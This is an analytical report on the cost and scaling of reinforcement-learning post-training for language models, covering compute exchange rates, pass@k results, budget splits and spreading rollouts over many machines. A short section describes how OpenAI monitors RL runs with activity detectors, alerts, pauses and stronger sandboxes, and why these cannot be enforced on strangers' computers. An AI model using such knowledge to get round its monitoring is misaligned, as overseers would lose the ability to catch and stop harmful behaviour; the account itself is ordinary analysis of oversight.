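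He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute (100 × 100). A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

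OpenAI's later chart for o3 roughly agrees, since the score rises from about 26% to 88% over the chart's 10,000-fold range. The finished o3 also matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 cut token use by a similar factor relative to o3 on two other tests, and Ord notes that another tenfold increase in RL compute would explain this. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

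He then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to repeat one of the big early jumps, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies had estimated the equivalent increase in inference compute at about 1,000 times. Squaring that gives a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Scaling RL was still good value at first because labs were spending so little on it. Suppose that pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110. Once RL also costs 100, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 200 to 1,100, and each one after that raises the total almost tenfold. In November 2025, Ord expected that labs might be able to increase RL another 10- or 100-fold before it stopped being cheap to scale.

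Labs could have good reason to continue even if his exchange rate is right, because they pay for training once and for inference with every answer. Heavy RL spending therefore makes most sense for companies with many customers. A hypothetical lab might spend $0.5 billion on pretraining, the same on RL, and $10 billion on serving the model. Increasing its RL spending tenfold would cost an extra $4.5 billion. If the model then needed only a third of the tokens for the same quality, the lab would save about $6.7 billion on serving. A developer with the same training costs but only $1 billion of serving costs would save less than $0.7 billion, and would do better to let its model think longer.

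### How much a rollout can teach

A month earlier, Ord had made a separate argument about how much information a model receives for each token it processes, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but text is partly predictable, so a model well into its training gets only about 3 bits per token. In RL, the model may learn only whether a whole rollout succeeded, which is at most 1 bit. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For a million tokens, a reasonable guess for long agent tasks, it is at most 0.000001 bits per token, about 3 million times less than in pretraining.

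The limit of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a model that solves 1% of its tasks, this comes to about 0.08 bits per rollout. A weak model therefore learns much less from the same number of rollouts.

These numbers are upper limits on what a model can learn. He notes that graders can give partial credit, which carries more information, and that one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment. He guesses that RL produces deep skill in the areas that labs train on, with less of the unplanned breadth that came from pretraining.

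The information argument also doesn't explain the flatter line on OpenAI's chart. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. The slope falls only if efficiency keeps getting worse during training, which could happen if rollouts keep getting longer. If their length grew in proportion to the number of steps, for example, 100 times the compute would allow only 10 times as many steps. That could explain a halved slope, but in that case a lab could improve the returns by controlling rollout length.

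### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, paying for that thinking often makes more sense than paying for more RL. The reply adds that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. But RL does this mostly by making long outputs useful, so customers still have to pay for those outputs.

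It objects that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so expensive answers soon get cheaper. It also objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a handful of points read off charts with missing numbers. Better algorithms could change that figure greatly, since the ScaleRL curve is more than twice as steep as the one for GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

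The second objection is strong. Ord did find a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, so the hundredfold range isn't a guess. But most of his evidence comes from one company and one mathematics competition, and his result is very sensitive to the slope. If better methods doubled the slope of the RL line and left the inference line alone, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL, not 10,000 times more. The millionfold estimate is weaker still, because it squares an already rough number.

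Falling costs are a weaker objection, at least for RL budgets. Cheaper inference helps anyone who wants last year's performance, but a lab can't use it to estimate how much more RL it needs for next year's.

The argument still holds on one point, the simple arithmetic of training costs once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Both sides also describe gains that are, at best, roughly equal for each tenfold increase in compute. Models have improved greatly since then, but labs have been improving pretraining at the same time, so those improvements can't show how much a given increase in RL compute helps.

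### Reliability and new abilities

A higher pass rate can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more consistently solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k measures the range of problems it can solve at all.

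Cheng and colleagues used RL on mathematics to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Usually, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell below the original model's level. One exception was BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model almost never solved, where pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that those strategies were new to the model.

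RL on mathematics also improved some unrelated skills and damaged others, and the same training often improved a skill in one model but damaged it in the other. This somewhat supports Ord's guess about breadth.

Reliability in long tasks is worth a lot of money. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A lab selling agents therefore has reason to pay for RL even if the training adds few new abilities. For a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, a poorer developer could instead run the original model many times and keep an answer that passes the check.

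### How much the base model matters

Khatri and colleagues took the pretrained model as given. Shen and colleagues varied both pretraining and RL in chess experiments, which would cost far too much with large language models. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and applied RL to four sizes between 20 million and 680 million. A model got a reward of 1 if it found every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise.

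Few of their RL runs lasted long enough to show a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line to the part of the curve before it flattens:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, and L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the model's score at C_ref, and a lower pretraining loss very reliably predicts a higher score. The second term is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain grows with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

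A weak base model therefore starts behind and gains less from additional RL compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 12 points behind its rival and gains 4 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. It would need 1,000 times as much RL compute to reach its rival's current score, and the rival would gain more than 4 points from each tenfold increase of its own.

The study also examined how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. When the total is small, nearly all should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little with a poor model. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. The fitted law gives a share of about 20% at the point where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% at the point where a 680-million-parameter model does. These results are for pass@1.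 On pass@16, the larger models gained almost nothing from RL and sometimes got slightly worse, so extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

These shares are lower than the half that xAI's slide implied for Grok 4, but chess is a poor guide to the exact split. The models wrote only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and their pretraining data came from the same game used later in RL. A language model has to learn some skills that have few examples in ordinary text, such as using software over many turns, and that may justify a larger share for RL. Labs also reuse one base model for several rounds of RL.

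The direction of the result has somewhat better support. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with a language model of 1 billion parameters, using versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining helped in the same two ways. The repeat covers only one model size, far below the frontier, and the straight line no longer fits once a model has solved most of the test.

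### Dividing a fixed RL budget

A developer that has set its total RL compute must still decide how to divide it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided RL compute into generating rollouts, updating weights and running graders. They held the total roughly constant and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

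The best division of compute varied. With simple rule-based grading, the 3-billion-parameter model often earned the most reward when about 72% of the compute went to weight updates. When a second model graded the individual steps of the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. With larger models, the same budget covered fewer rollouts and updates because each token required more compute.

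The best split also depended on the measure of success. Runs with more updates often had higher final-answer accuracy, but runs with fewer updates often scored higher when a model graded the quality of their reasoning. The differences in accuracy are too small to rely on, because the best runs for the five kinds of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

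The results are also limited because each task had only two rollouts. A model with a 50% success rate would get equal scores on half of its tasks and learn nothing from them. Developers who use 16 rollouts per task may find a different balance. Khatri and colleagues tried between 8 and 32 rollouts per task, with the total batch held constant, and found almost no difference. Rather than claim a general rule, Wilhelm and Kao suggest using a small set of trial runs to find a promising range of settings. In their final test, this method did not beat the best overall setting they already had.

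### A weak base model and a small budget

A developer with a weak base model should usually replace the model before spending more on RL. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt and makes 16 attempts per task, all 16 fail on about 85% of tasks, and the model learns nothing from those tasks. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts almost never has this problem. Easier tasks help the weak model learn something, but they don't remove the double handicap seen in the chess experiments.

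A small developer can replace its model cheaply by downloading one that it could never have paid to pretrain. A larger model makes every rollout more expensive, so the best choice is the strongest model for which the developer can afford enough rollouts. It may not need a huge collection of problems. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites experiments on Qwen2.5 models in which reusing the same data up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new data.

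With a good base model, a small budget can buy a large improvement on a narrow task. The standard ScaleRL run made half of its possible gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours and, by the fitted curve, 93% in 10,000. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $30,000. A small developer should choose settings that work well at its own budget, even if others could eventually reach better performance, and stop training when the gains level off. If it has few users, having the model write longer answers will probably improve results more cheaply than further training.

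With $30,000, a small developer can get most of the improvement that RL can give a modest model on one kind of problem. That would not pay for the longer rollouts, larger batches and wider range of tasks that a frontier lab uses to raise the maximum performance RL can reach. The lab may also have a better, unpublished base model.

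## Which parts of the bill can be spread over many places?

A developer can move almost every item on an RL bill to scattered machines, at least in part. Rollouts are the easiest to move because each one is independent of the others, and they are usually the largest item. Weight updates are the hardest because the machines sharing this work must exchange huge amounts of data. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, strangers' computers can already generate the rollouts. For the trillion-parameter models that large companies now train, developers can realistically spread the work between well-connected data centres, but not over people's homes.

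### INTELLECT-2 on strangers' machines

The best-documented test is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained in the spring of 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and generate rollouts, while the trainer stayed on a cluster Prime Intellect trusted. The company started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team had already trained with a lot of RL.

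After every step, the contributors needed the new weights, a 62 GB file. Prime Intellect sent it through relay servers, much as video sites distribute films. The trainer streamed the file in pieces, so contributors could start downloading before the relays had all of it. Each contributor then computed a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file is intact. If the code was wrong, the contributor discarded the file rather than downloading it again, because the weights would probably be out of date by the time a second download finished. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. Contributors could have reduced the load on the relays by passing pieces to one another, but Jaghouar and colleagues decided against this because it would have revealed each contributor's internet address to the others.

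In the main run, the contributors needed another 29 minutes after the broadcast to produce enough checked rollouts for a batch, so the batch was ready 43 minutes after the weights left the trainer. The trainer took about 21 minutes per step, so the rollouts came from a model about two steps old. The developers had planned for this lag, and the trainer was rarely idle.

In an earlier test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well from rollouts that were up to four steps stale as from fresh ones. The test limited context to 2,048 tokens, so it is weak evidence about long agent tasks.

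Contributors earned rewards for valid rollouts, so they had a reason to cheat, such as by running a smaller model. Prime Intellect used a method called TOPLOC to detect this. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state. A trusted validator later runs the finished text through the real model and compares the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can process all the tokens in parallel, and producing the fingerprints slows generation by only about 1%. The validators checked a random sample of the rollouts, and contributors who submitted bad ones were removed from the pool.

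A contributor could cheat by generating text with a small model and then running the large one over it to get the right fingerprints, so the validators also checked whether the large model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. Contributors could also save money by ending rollouts early, so the validators rejected any rollout that ended where the model's probability of stopping was 10% or less. A fixed formula assigned problems to each machine so that nobody could pick the easy ones.

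### Why generation took four times as much compute as training

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training in their two main experiments, and about 4 times as much in their later discussion. One reason is that they discarded groups in which all rollouts had equal scores, and kept generating until the remaining groups filled a batch. If 60% of groups are discarded, filling a batch of 256 tasks takes 640 groups at 16 rollouts each, or 10,240 rollouts instead of 4,096, while the amount of training stays the same.

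Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole ratio. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so filtering alone would produce a ratio of 4 only if 12 tokens were generated for every one used in training. It seems unlikely that the developers discarded eleven of every twelve rollouts, because they had already removed many problems that were too easy or too hard. If the ratio reflects the machines' capacity and not only the arithmetic they performed, part of it comes from the time chips spend waiting for memory during generation.

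A higher ratio makes a run better suited to scattered machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues call the extra generation convenient for this reason. But it increases the total bill, because the trainer costs as much as before and the contributors do extra work that the trainer never uses. Choosing the right problems is still worth some expense. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards barely rose until the researchers limited the training set to problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts.

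Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a cheaper filter, used for a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active per token. The system first generates 16 rollouts per task and adds 128 more only if the success rate is in a useful range. If 60% of tasks fail this test, the average is about 67 rollouts per task instead of 144. A developer that filters this way saves money but also has fewer rollouts to distribute across sites.

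### A small improvement over QwQ-32B

INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly higher than the model it started from.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

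Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the largest gain in the table. The developers also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning to a length set by the user, but it did not learn to do this.

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to the RL that QwQ-32B had already undergone, and suggests using a better base model or better tasks. This is plausible, since rewards on the training problems rose significantly and the small test had found no harm from stale rollouts. Only a matching run in one building could show whether spreading the work over many places also limited the gains. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that untrusted machines can supply usable rollouts, but the trained model was hardly better than QwQ-32B, which anyone could download for free.

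Prime Intellect specialises in distributed training, but it ran the RL for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster. The run was still asynchronous, and Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI still ranked INTELLECT-2, with rollouts from more than 800 machines, as the largest decentralized RL run. No larger public run seems to have followed.

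*ECHO-2* combines a central trainer with remote rollout machines and lets the developer choose how stale the rollouts may be. *AuroraRL* (2026) has a similar design with a stricter staleness limit of one step. Its rollout machines are clusters of data-centre GPUs in several regions, with links of up to 10 gigabits per second between the trainer and the relays, which is a much easier setup than using home computers.

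### Sending a trillion parameters

INTELLECT-2's weights took 14 minutes to reach the contributors. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. The table gives the time for one machine to receive the weights. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second.

| Link | All weights at 8 bits (1 TB) | All weights at 16 bits (2 TB) | A hundredth of the 16-bit data (20 GB) |
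|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 60 Mbit/s | 37 hours | 74 hours | 44 minutes |

Home downloads are often faster than uploads, but at 300 megabits per second the 8-bit weights still take more than 7 hours to download. Microsoft AI used 16 bits for both training and generation, so the middle column is more realistic for a similar run. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*, the company has since used the same RL software for a model with three trillion parameters, which would triple all the transfer times in the table.

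The last column is possible because RL changes the weights very little at each step. INTELLECT-2's learning rate, which is roughly how far one update moves a weight with the usual methods, was 0.0000003. In the common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.01, a plausible size for a weight, are about 0.00006 apart, so an update changes the rounded value only about once in 200 times. The trainer can send just the values that changed, and every machine still ends up with exactly the right weights.

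*AuroraRL* reports that about 1% of the weights change in each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that sending only the changed weights cut the data sent by a factor of more than 100 in a live test over the public internet, without affecting training. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) applies the same idea to trillion-parameter models.

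With such compression, even a home connection could keep up with a slow trainer. A new contributor would first have to download all the weights, and one that went offline would have to catch up on the updates it missed. Still, bandwidth is a much weaker objection than it was in 2025.

Sending the rollouts back is easier. A million tokens take up about 4 MB at 4 bytes each. Microsoft AI's method for keeping training stable adds to this, because the trainer must also receive a record of which experts (the interchangeable parts of a mixture-of-experts model) handled each token. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 8 of 512 experts in each of 39 layers, so the record takes up about 350 bytes per token, or 350 MB for a million tokens. A home connection can upload that in under a minute.

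### Fitting the model into memory

Memory is a harder limit. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 GB. The weights of INTELLECT-2 need at least two or three such cards, while a trillion parameters at 8 bits need 32 cards of 32 GB, before counting the memory for rollouts. MAI-Thinking-1 uses only 35 billion parameters for any one token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all the model's parameters quickly accessible.

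A contributor could compress the weights further, but even at 4 bits they would fill 16 cards, and the compressed model would write slightly different text from the one in training. TOPLOC reliably detects this compression. Microsoft AI also found that lower precision made RL less stable, because it widens the mismatch between the generating machines and the trainer. This mismatch is harder to control across many kinds of machine.

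Several homes could instead share one copy of the model, each holding a few layers. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect split models this way in SYNTHETIC-2, a project for producing training data. But every new token has to pass through all the layers before the model can start the next token. If 32 homes each add a delay of 30 milliseconds, one token takes about a second, and generating a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes more than a day. The group could work on many rollouts at once, so its total output might be reasonable, but each rollout would be very stale by the time it reached the trainer.

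Servers with eight data-centre GPUs don't have this problem. Eight chips with 141 GB each can hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits and leave about 130 GB for rollouts.

### When one rollout takes an hour and a half

The rollouts in INTELLECT-2's main run had target lengths of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. In Lambert's Microsoft AI data, the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, or about 22 seconds per turn. Web development took 58 minutes and 104 turns, while a competitive programming problem took 34 minutes in a single turn. Ordinary tool use took 12 minutes, and following instructions took 2.

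Long rollouts make broadcast time less important in one respect, because a machine that works on the same task for 93 minutes can download new weights in the background. But long rollouts also become staler. If the trainer completes a step every 20 minutes, it will complete between four and five steps during a median software-engineering rollout, even when the weights arrive instantly. A 2.2-hour broadcast adds almost seven more, which brings the total lag to about 11 steps, well beyond the four that Prime Intellect tested.

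A developer can reduce the lag by giving a machine new weights in the middle of a rollout. *Iris* (2026) describes a similar method for training a web-search agent. The system interrupts long rollouts, keeps the completed turns and continues later with newer weights. It then corrects for the different versions of the model that wrote each rollout. It starts roughly twice as many rollouts as it needs, to keep the GPUs busy. All of this runs on one cluster, so *Iris* doesn't show how well the method would work over the internet.

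*WAR* (2026) reports that the working memory for a single long rollout can grow to tens of gigabytes, which would fill a gaming card's memory even if the model took no space. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes tasks with hundreds of dependent steps, some of which continue long after the others have finished. A home computer that its owner switches off every evening is poorly suited to such tasks.

A rollout should stay on one machine. At each turn the model needs the whole history of the task, and it normally keeps its earlier calculations in memory. If a machine had to process the history again at each of 249 equally long turns, it would process about 125 times as much text as the final transcript contains. Microsoft AI avoids nearly all of this repetition by reusing stored calculations for 97–98% of the text. If the machine disappears, another has to process the full history once before continuing.

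A developer that can rent extra machines anywhere can adapt more easily than one with a fixed cluster when generation takes up more time as a run progresses. *Libra* (2026) reports an agent run in which the average length grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens, so generation gradually came to take longer than training. Large central systems already have to cope with unreliable machines too. Microsoft AI says that its inference servers regularly crash or hang, and that its software sends the affected requests to other servers without losing the rollouts.

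### Graders

Grading by simple rules is easy to spread over many places. INTELLECT-2's contributors tested answers to programming problems on their own machines, in a sandbox (a closed-off area where a program can do little damage). Jaghouar and colleagues considered this safe enough for short algorithmic problems but wanted stronger isolation for tasks in which the model can use files. A developer that distrusts a reported score can rerun the check using almost no compute.

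For factual questions, Microsoft AI uses a language model to judge whether an answer is correct and how confident it sounds, and gives confident errors the lowest reward. Other graders compare several answers to the same task, so those answers must first be collected in one place. That place can be anywhere, because text takes little bandwidth to send.

Comparing rollouts can take a lot of compute. If a grader compared every pair among 16 rollouts, it would make 120 comparisons and read each rollout 15 times. Reading is much faster than writing, but a large grader has to fit into memory, just like the model in training.

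Graders can be spread over many places, but developers may prefer to keep them near the trainer. *Iris* uses a model to compare each final answer with a reference answer, and runs it in the same cluster as the trainer and the rollouts. Training therefore does not depend on an outside service that may be slow or unavailable. A developer with a suitable cluster gains little from spreading graders out.

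### Environments

Running an environment mostly requires ordinary processors and memory, and the environment doesn't have to be next to the model. In *QwenGyre*, the software that manages the task sends its requests to the model through a proxy, which can switch to a different machine while the task continues. A tenth of a second of network delay on each of 249 turns would lengthen a 93-minute rollout by only 25 seconds. Home computers could do this job even for a trillion-parameter model, provided that the sandbox is secure.

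The money spent on building environments goes to people, who can also work anywhere. Jaghouar and colleagues hope that open-source contributors will build environments together, but the frontier labs mostly pay for theirs. At the price Kourabi and Patel give, about $20,000 per imitation website, 300 sites cost about $6 million.

This cost does not depend on how many machines run the environments or where those machines are. A lab that generates 10 million rollouts with the set of websites pays $0.60 per rollout for it, while a smaller developer that generates 100,000 pays $60. Sharing the environments would reduce this difference, since software costs almost nothing to copy, but the companies that sell them have no reason to give them away.

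### Monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of its RL runs is harder to spread over many places. It adds roughly 20% to the monitored inference compute, though the percentage varies a good deal between workloads.

The detectors that check the model's internal activity need to run where the model runs. In MAI-Thinking-1, one layer's activity takes up about 13 KB per token at 16 bits, so a million-token rollout produces about 13 GB, compared with 4 MB for the text. The larger models that investigate suspicious cases mainly read text, so they could run elsewhere.

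Control over the machines is a bigger problem than data. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and if its staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30, they are expected to pause the activity. It also requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and has added controls that keep riskier work away from the internet. A lab can't guarantee any of this on a stranger's computer, because the owner controls the machine and its connection. The rules apply to RL with tools on OpenAI's more capable models, the kind of training that also needs the longest rollouts.

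### Weight updates

INTELLECT-2 left the weight updates on one trusted cluster, and *AuroraRL* and *ECHO-2* do the same. If several sites share this work in the ordinary way, they have to combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. A model with 32 billion parameters has 128 GB of gradients at 32 bits each. A model with a trillion parameters has 4 TB, which takes almost 9 hours to send once over a 1-gigabit link.

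The trainer also needs more memory than the generating machines. With common methods, it stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradients and the optimizer's records of past updates. For a trillion parameters, that is about 16 TB, the combined memory of 500 gaming cards with 32 GB each.

Researchers have found ways around both limits in pretraining. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything, and quality falls only slightly. But this drop in quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If this trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a central cluster for the same result.

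*Agora* (2026) spreads pretraining over the internet by giving each worker only a few layers of the model. Workers with the same layers regularly average their weights, and the system ignores a newcomer's contribution for a set number of steps. So weight updates can, in principle, be spread over many places. But Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Nobody seems to have shown that these methods work for RL on a trillion-parameter model.

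Training specialist models is a more practical way to divide the updates. Microsoft AI trained one model for science, mathematics and competitive programming, another for agent tasks and a third for helpfulness and safety, and then trained a single model on their outputs. The three specialist runs don't need to exchange gradients, so they could take place in different cities, though each still requires a large cluster.

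The final stage may be harder to spread. In on-policy distillation, the newer recipe that Lambert describes, the final model generates its own rollouts and the specialist models guide it. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) warns that this kind of training needs samples from the current version of the model and tolerates little lag.

### How much of a frontier bill can move

Microsoft AI's largest RL job gives the best public indication of the proportions. It used 4,096 Nvidia GB300 chips for inference and 768 for the trainer, so about 84% of its 4,864 chips did work that could in principle be spread over many places. If the company added monitoring at OpenAI's rate, it would need roughly 820 more chips, and the trainer's share would fall from 16% to 13.5%. These shares cover only the chips in one job, not experiments or the cost of building environments, and other labs may divide their chips differently.

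A company with several data centres and fast links between them could probably spread most of that 84% across them. It could also rent machines from other cloud providers if it trusted them with its weights. Using strangers' servers is much less realistic for a frontier lab, because every machine that generates rollouts needs all or part of the model, and a lab that keeps its weights secret won't send them to people it doesn't know. A project that publishes its weights can use strangers' servers and check the results with TOPLOC.

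Home computers can practically do almost none of the work in a trillion-parameter run, apart from running environments and perhaps some small graders. For INTELLECT-2, a much smaller model, outside contributors supplied about four-fifths of the compute. The part of the work that stays in one place is also much larger for the big model. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, Microsoft AI's 768 trainer chips alone would cost about $2.2 million a month.

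## How much does spreading the work save, and could small contributors pool enough compute?

Moving rollouts to cheaper machines lowers only the rollout part of the bill. If that part is four-fifths of the total and the new machines cost half as much, the developer saves 40%. Frontier training costs grow fast enough to cancel that saving in about five months. Pooling can bring together far more compute than any small developer has, but it divides the bill among more people without lowering it. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs on pooled machines were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs.

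### How long a saving lasts

Let s be the share of the RL bill that is dispersible, and d the price of scattered machines as a fraction of the normal price. Let v be the overhead, meaning the extra work that scattering causes, such as checking rollouts and replacing those that arrive too late. The new bill, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − s) + s × d × (1 + v)

INTELLECT-2 used about four times as much compute for generation as for training, which corresponds to s = 0.8. If d = 0.5 and v = 0, the part that stays in place costs 20% of the old bill and the rest costs 40%, so the new bill is 60% of the old one.

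Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier run keeps rising. If it grows g-fold a year, the discounted bill climbs back to the original level after

t = ln(old bill / new bill) / ln(g)

years. In the example, the old bill is 1.67 times the new one. At fivefold growth a year, t is 0.51 / 1.61, or 0.32 years, which is just under four months.

Spending on training grows more slowly than compute, mainly because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth at fivefold a year for compute and 3.5-fold for the cost of training. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the growth in compute.

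Estimates of the growth in cost vary. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted hardware, energy and staff, and found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. OpenAI's planned increase in compute spending for 2026 is larger, at threefold.

Growth in cost is the better measure for comparing budgets. Cheaper chips also help small developers, who therefore only have to make up for the growth in their rivals' spending.

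| Case | New bill | Time bought at 5-fold growth | At 3.5-fold | At 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-price machines, no overhead | 60% | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Same, with 20% overhead | 68% | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Half-price machines, but only half the bill can move | 75% | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Quarter-price machines, no overhead | 40% | 7 months | 9 months | 10 months |
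| Free rollouts | 20% | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |

The last row shows the most that spreading the work could save at this value of s, because the trainer still costs a fifth of the original total. The third row may be closer to the truth for many runs, because INTELLECT-2's ratio leaves out the cost of building environments.

None of these growth rates is for RL spending alone, which has probably grown faster. If RL compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, a 40% saving would have offset less than four weeks of that growth. The saving also comes only once, so a developer that has already moved its rollouts to the cheapest machines it can find has to pay for the next year's growth in full.

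### Is half price realistic?

Small developers often pay more for compute than large labs. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Prices have risen since then, by about 30% in the first months of 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

Large labs rent newer chips in bulk. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put the base cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dylan Patel*). Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's GB200, which is newer than the H100, uses about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and does as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. A megawatt of these chips then equals about 1,200 H100s, so the labs pay $0.94 to $1.41 per hour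 for each H100 equivalent.

A small developer that rents H100s at the 2024 price therefore pays roughly one and a half to two times as much as a large lab for the same arithmetic, so d is well above 1 in that comparison. To bring d down to 0.5, the developer would need machines that cost between $0.47 and $0.71 per hour for each H100 equivalent.

Home computers might be that cheap. Suppose a computer with a good gaming card draws 500 watts, does a third as much work as an H100, and runs on electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The power costs 8.5 cents an hour, or about 26 cents for each hour of H100-equivalent work. If owners who already have the card want only their electricity covered, d falls to about 0.2. If they also want a profit equal to the electricity cost, d is about 0.4. So half price is reasonable for idle gaming cards, but those cards can only work on fairly small models.

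Gensyn's essay *GPT@home*, probably written in late 2024, also states that consumer hardware often delivers more performance per dollar than data-centre cards. Gensyn is a company that wants to train models on a worldwide network of devices.

However, newer data-centre chips may be pulling ahead in the work that RL now needs most. Epoch AI estimates in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity behind it grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips also do more with each unit of electricity, three to five times as much as the previous generation by Patel's estimate, so even a free old chip can be expensive to run.

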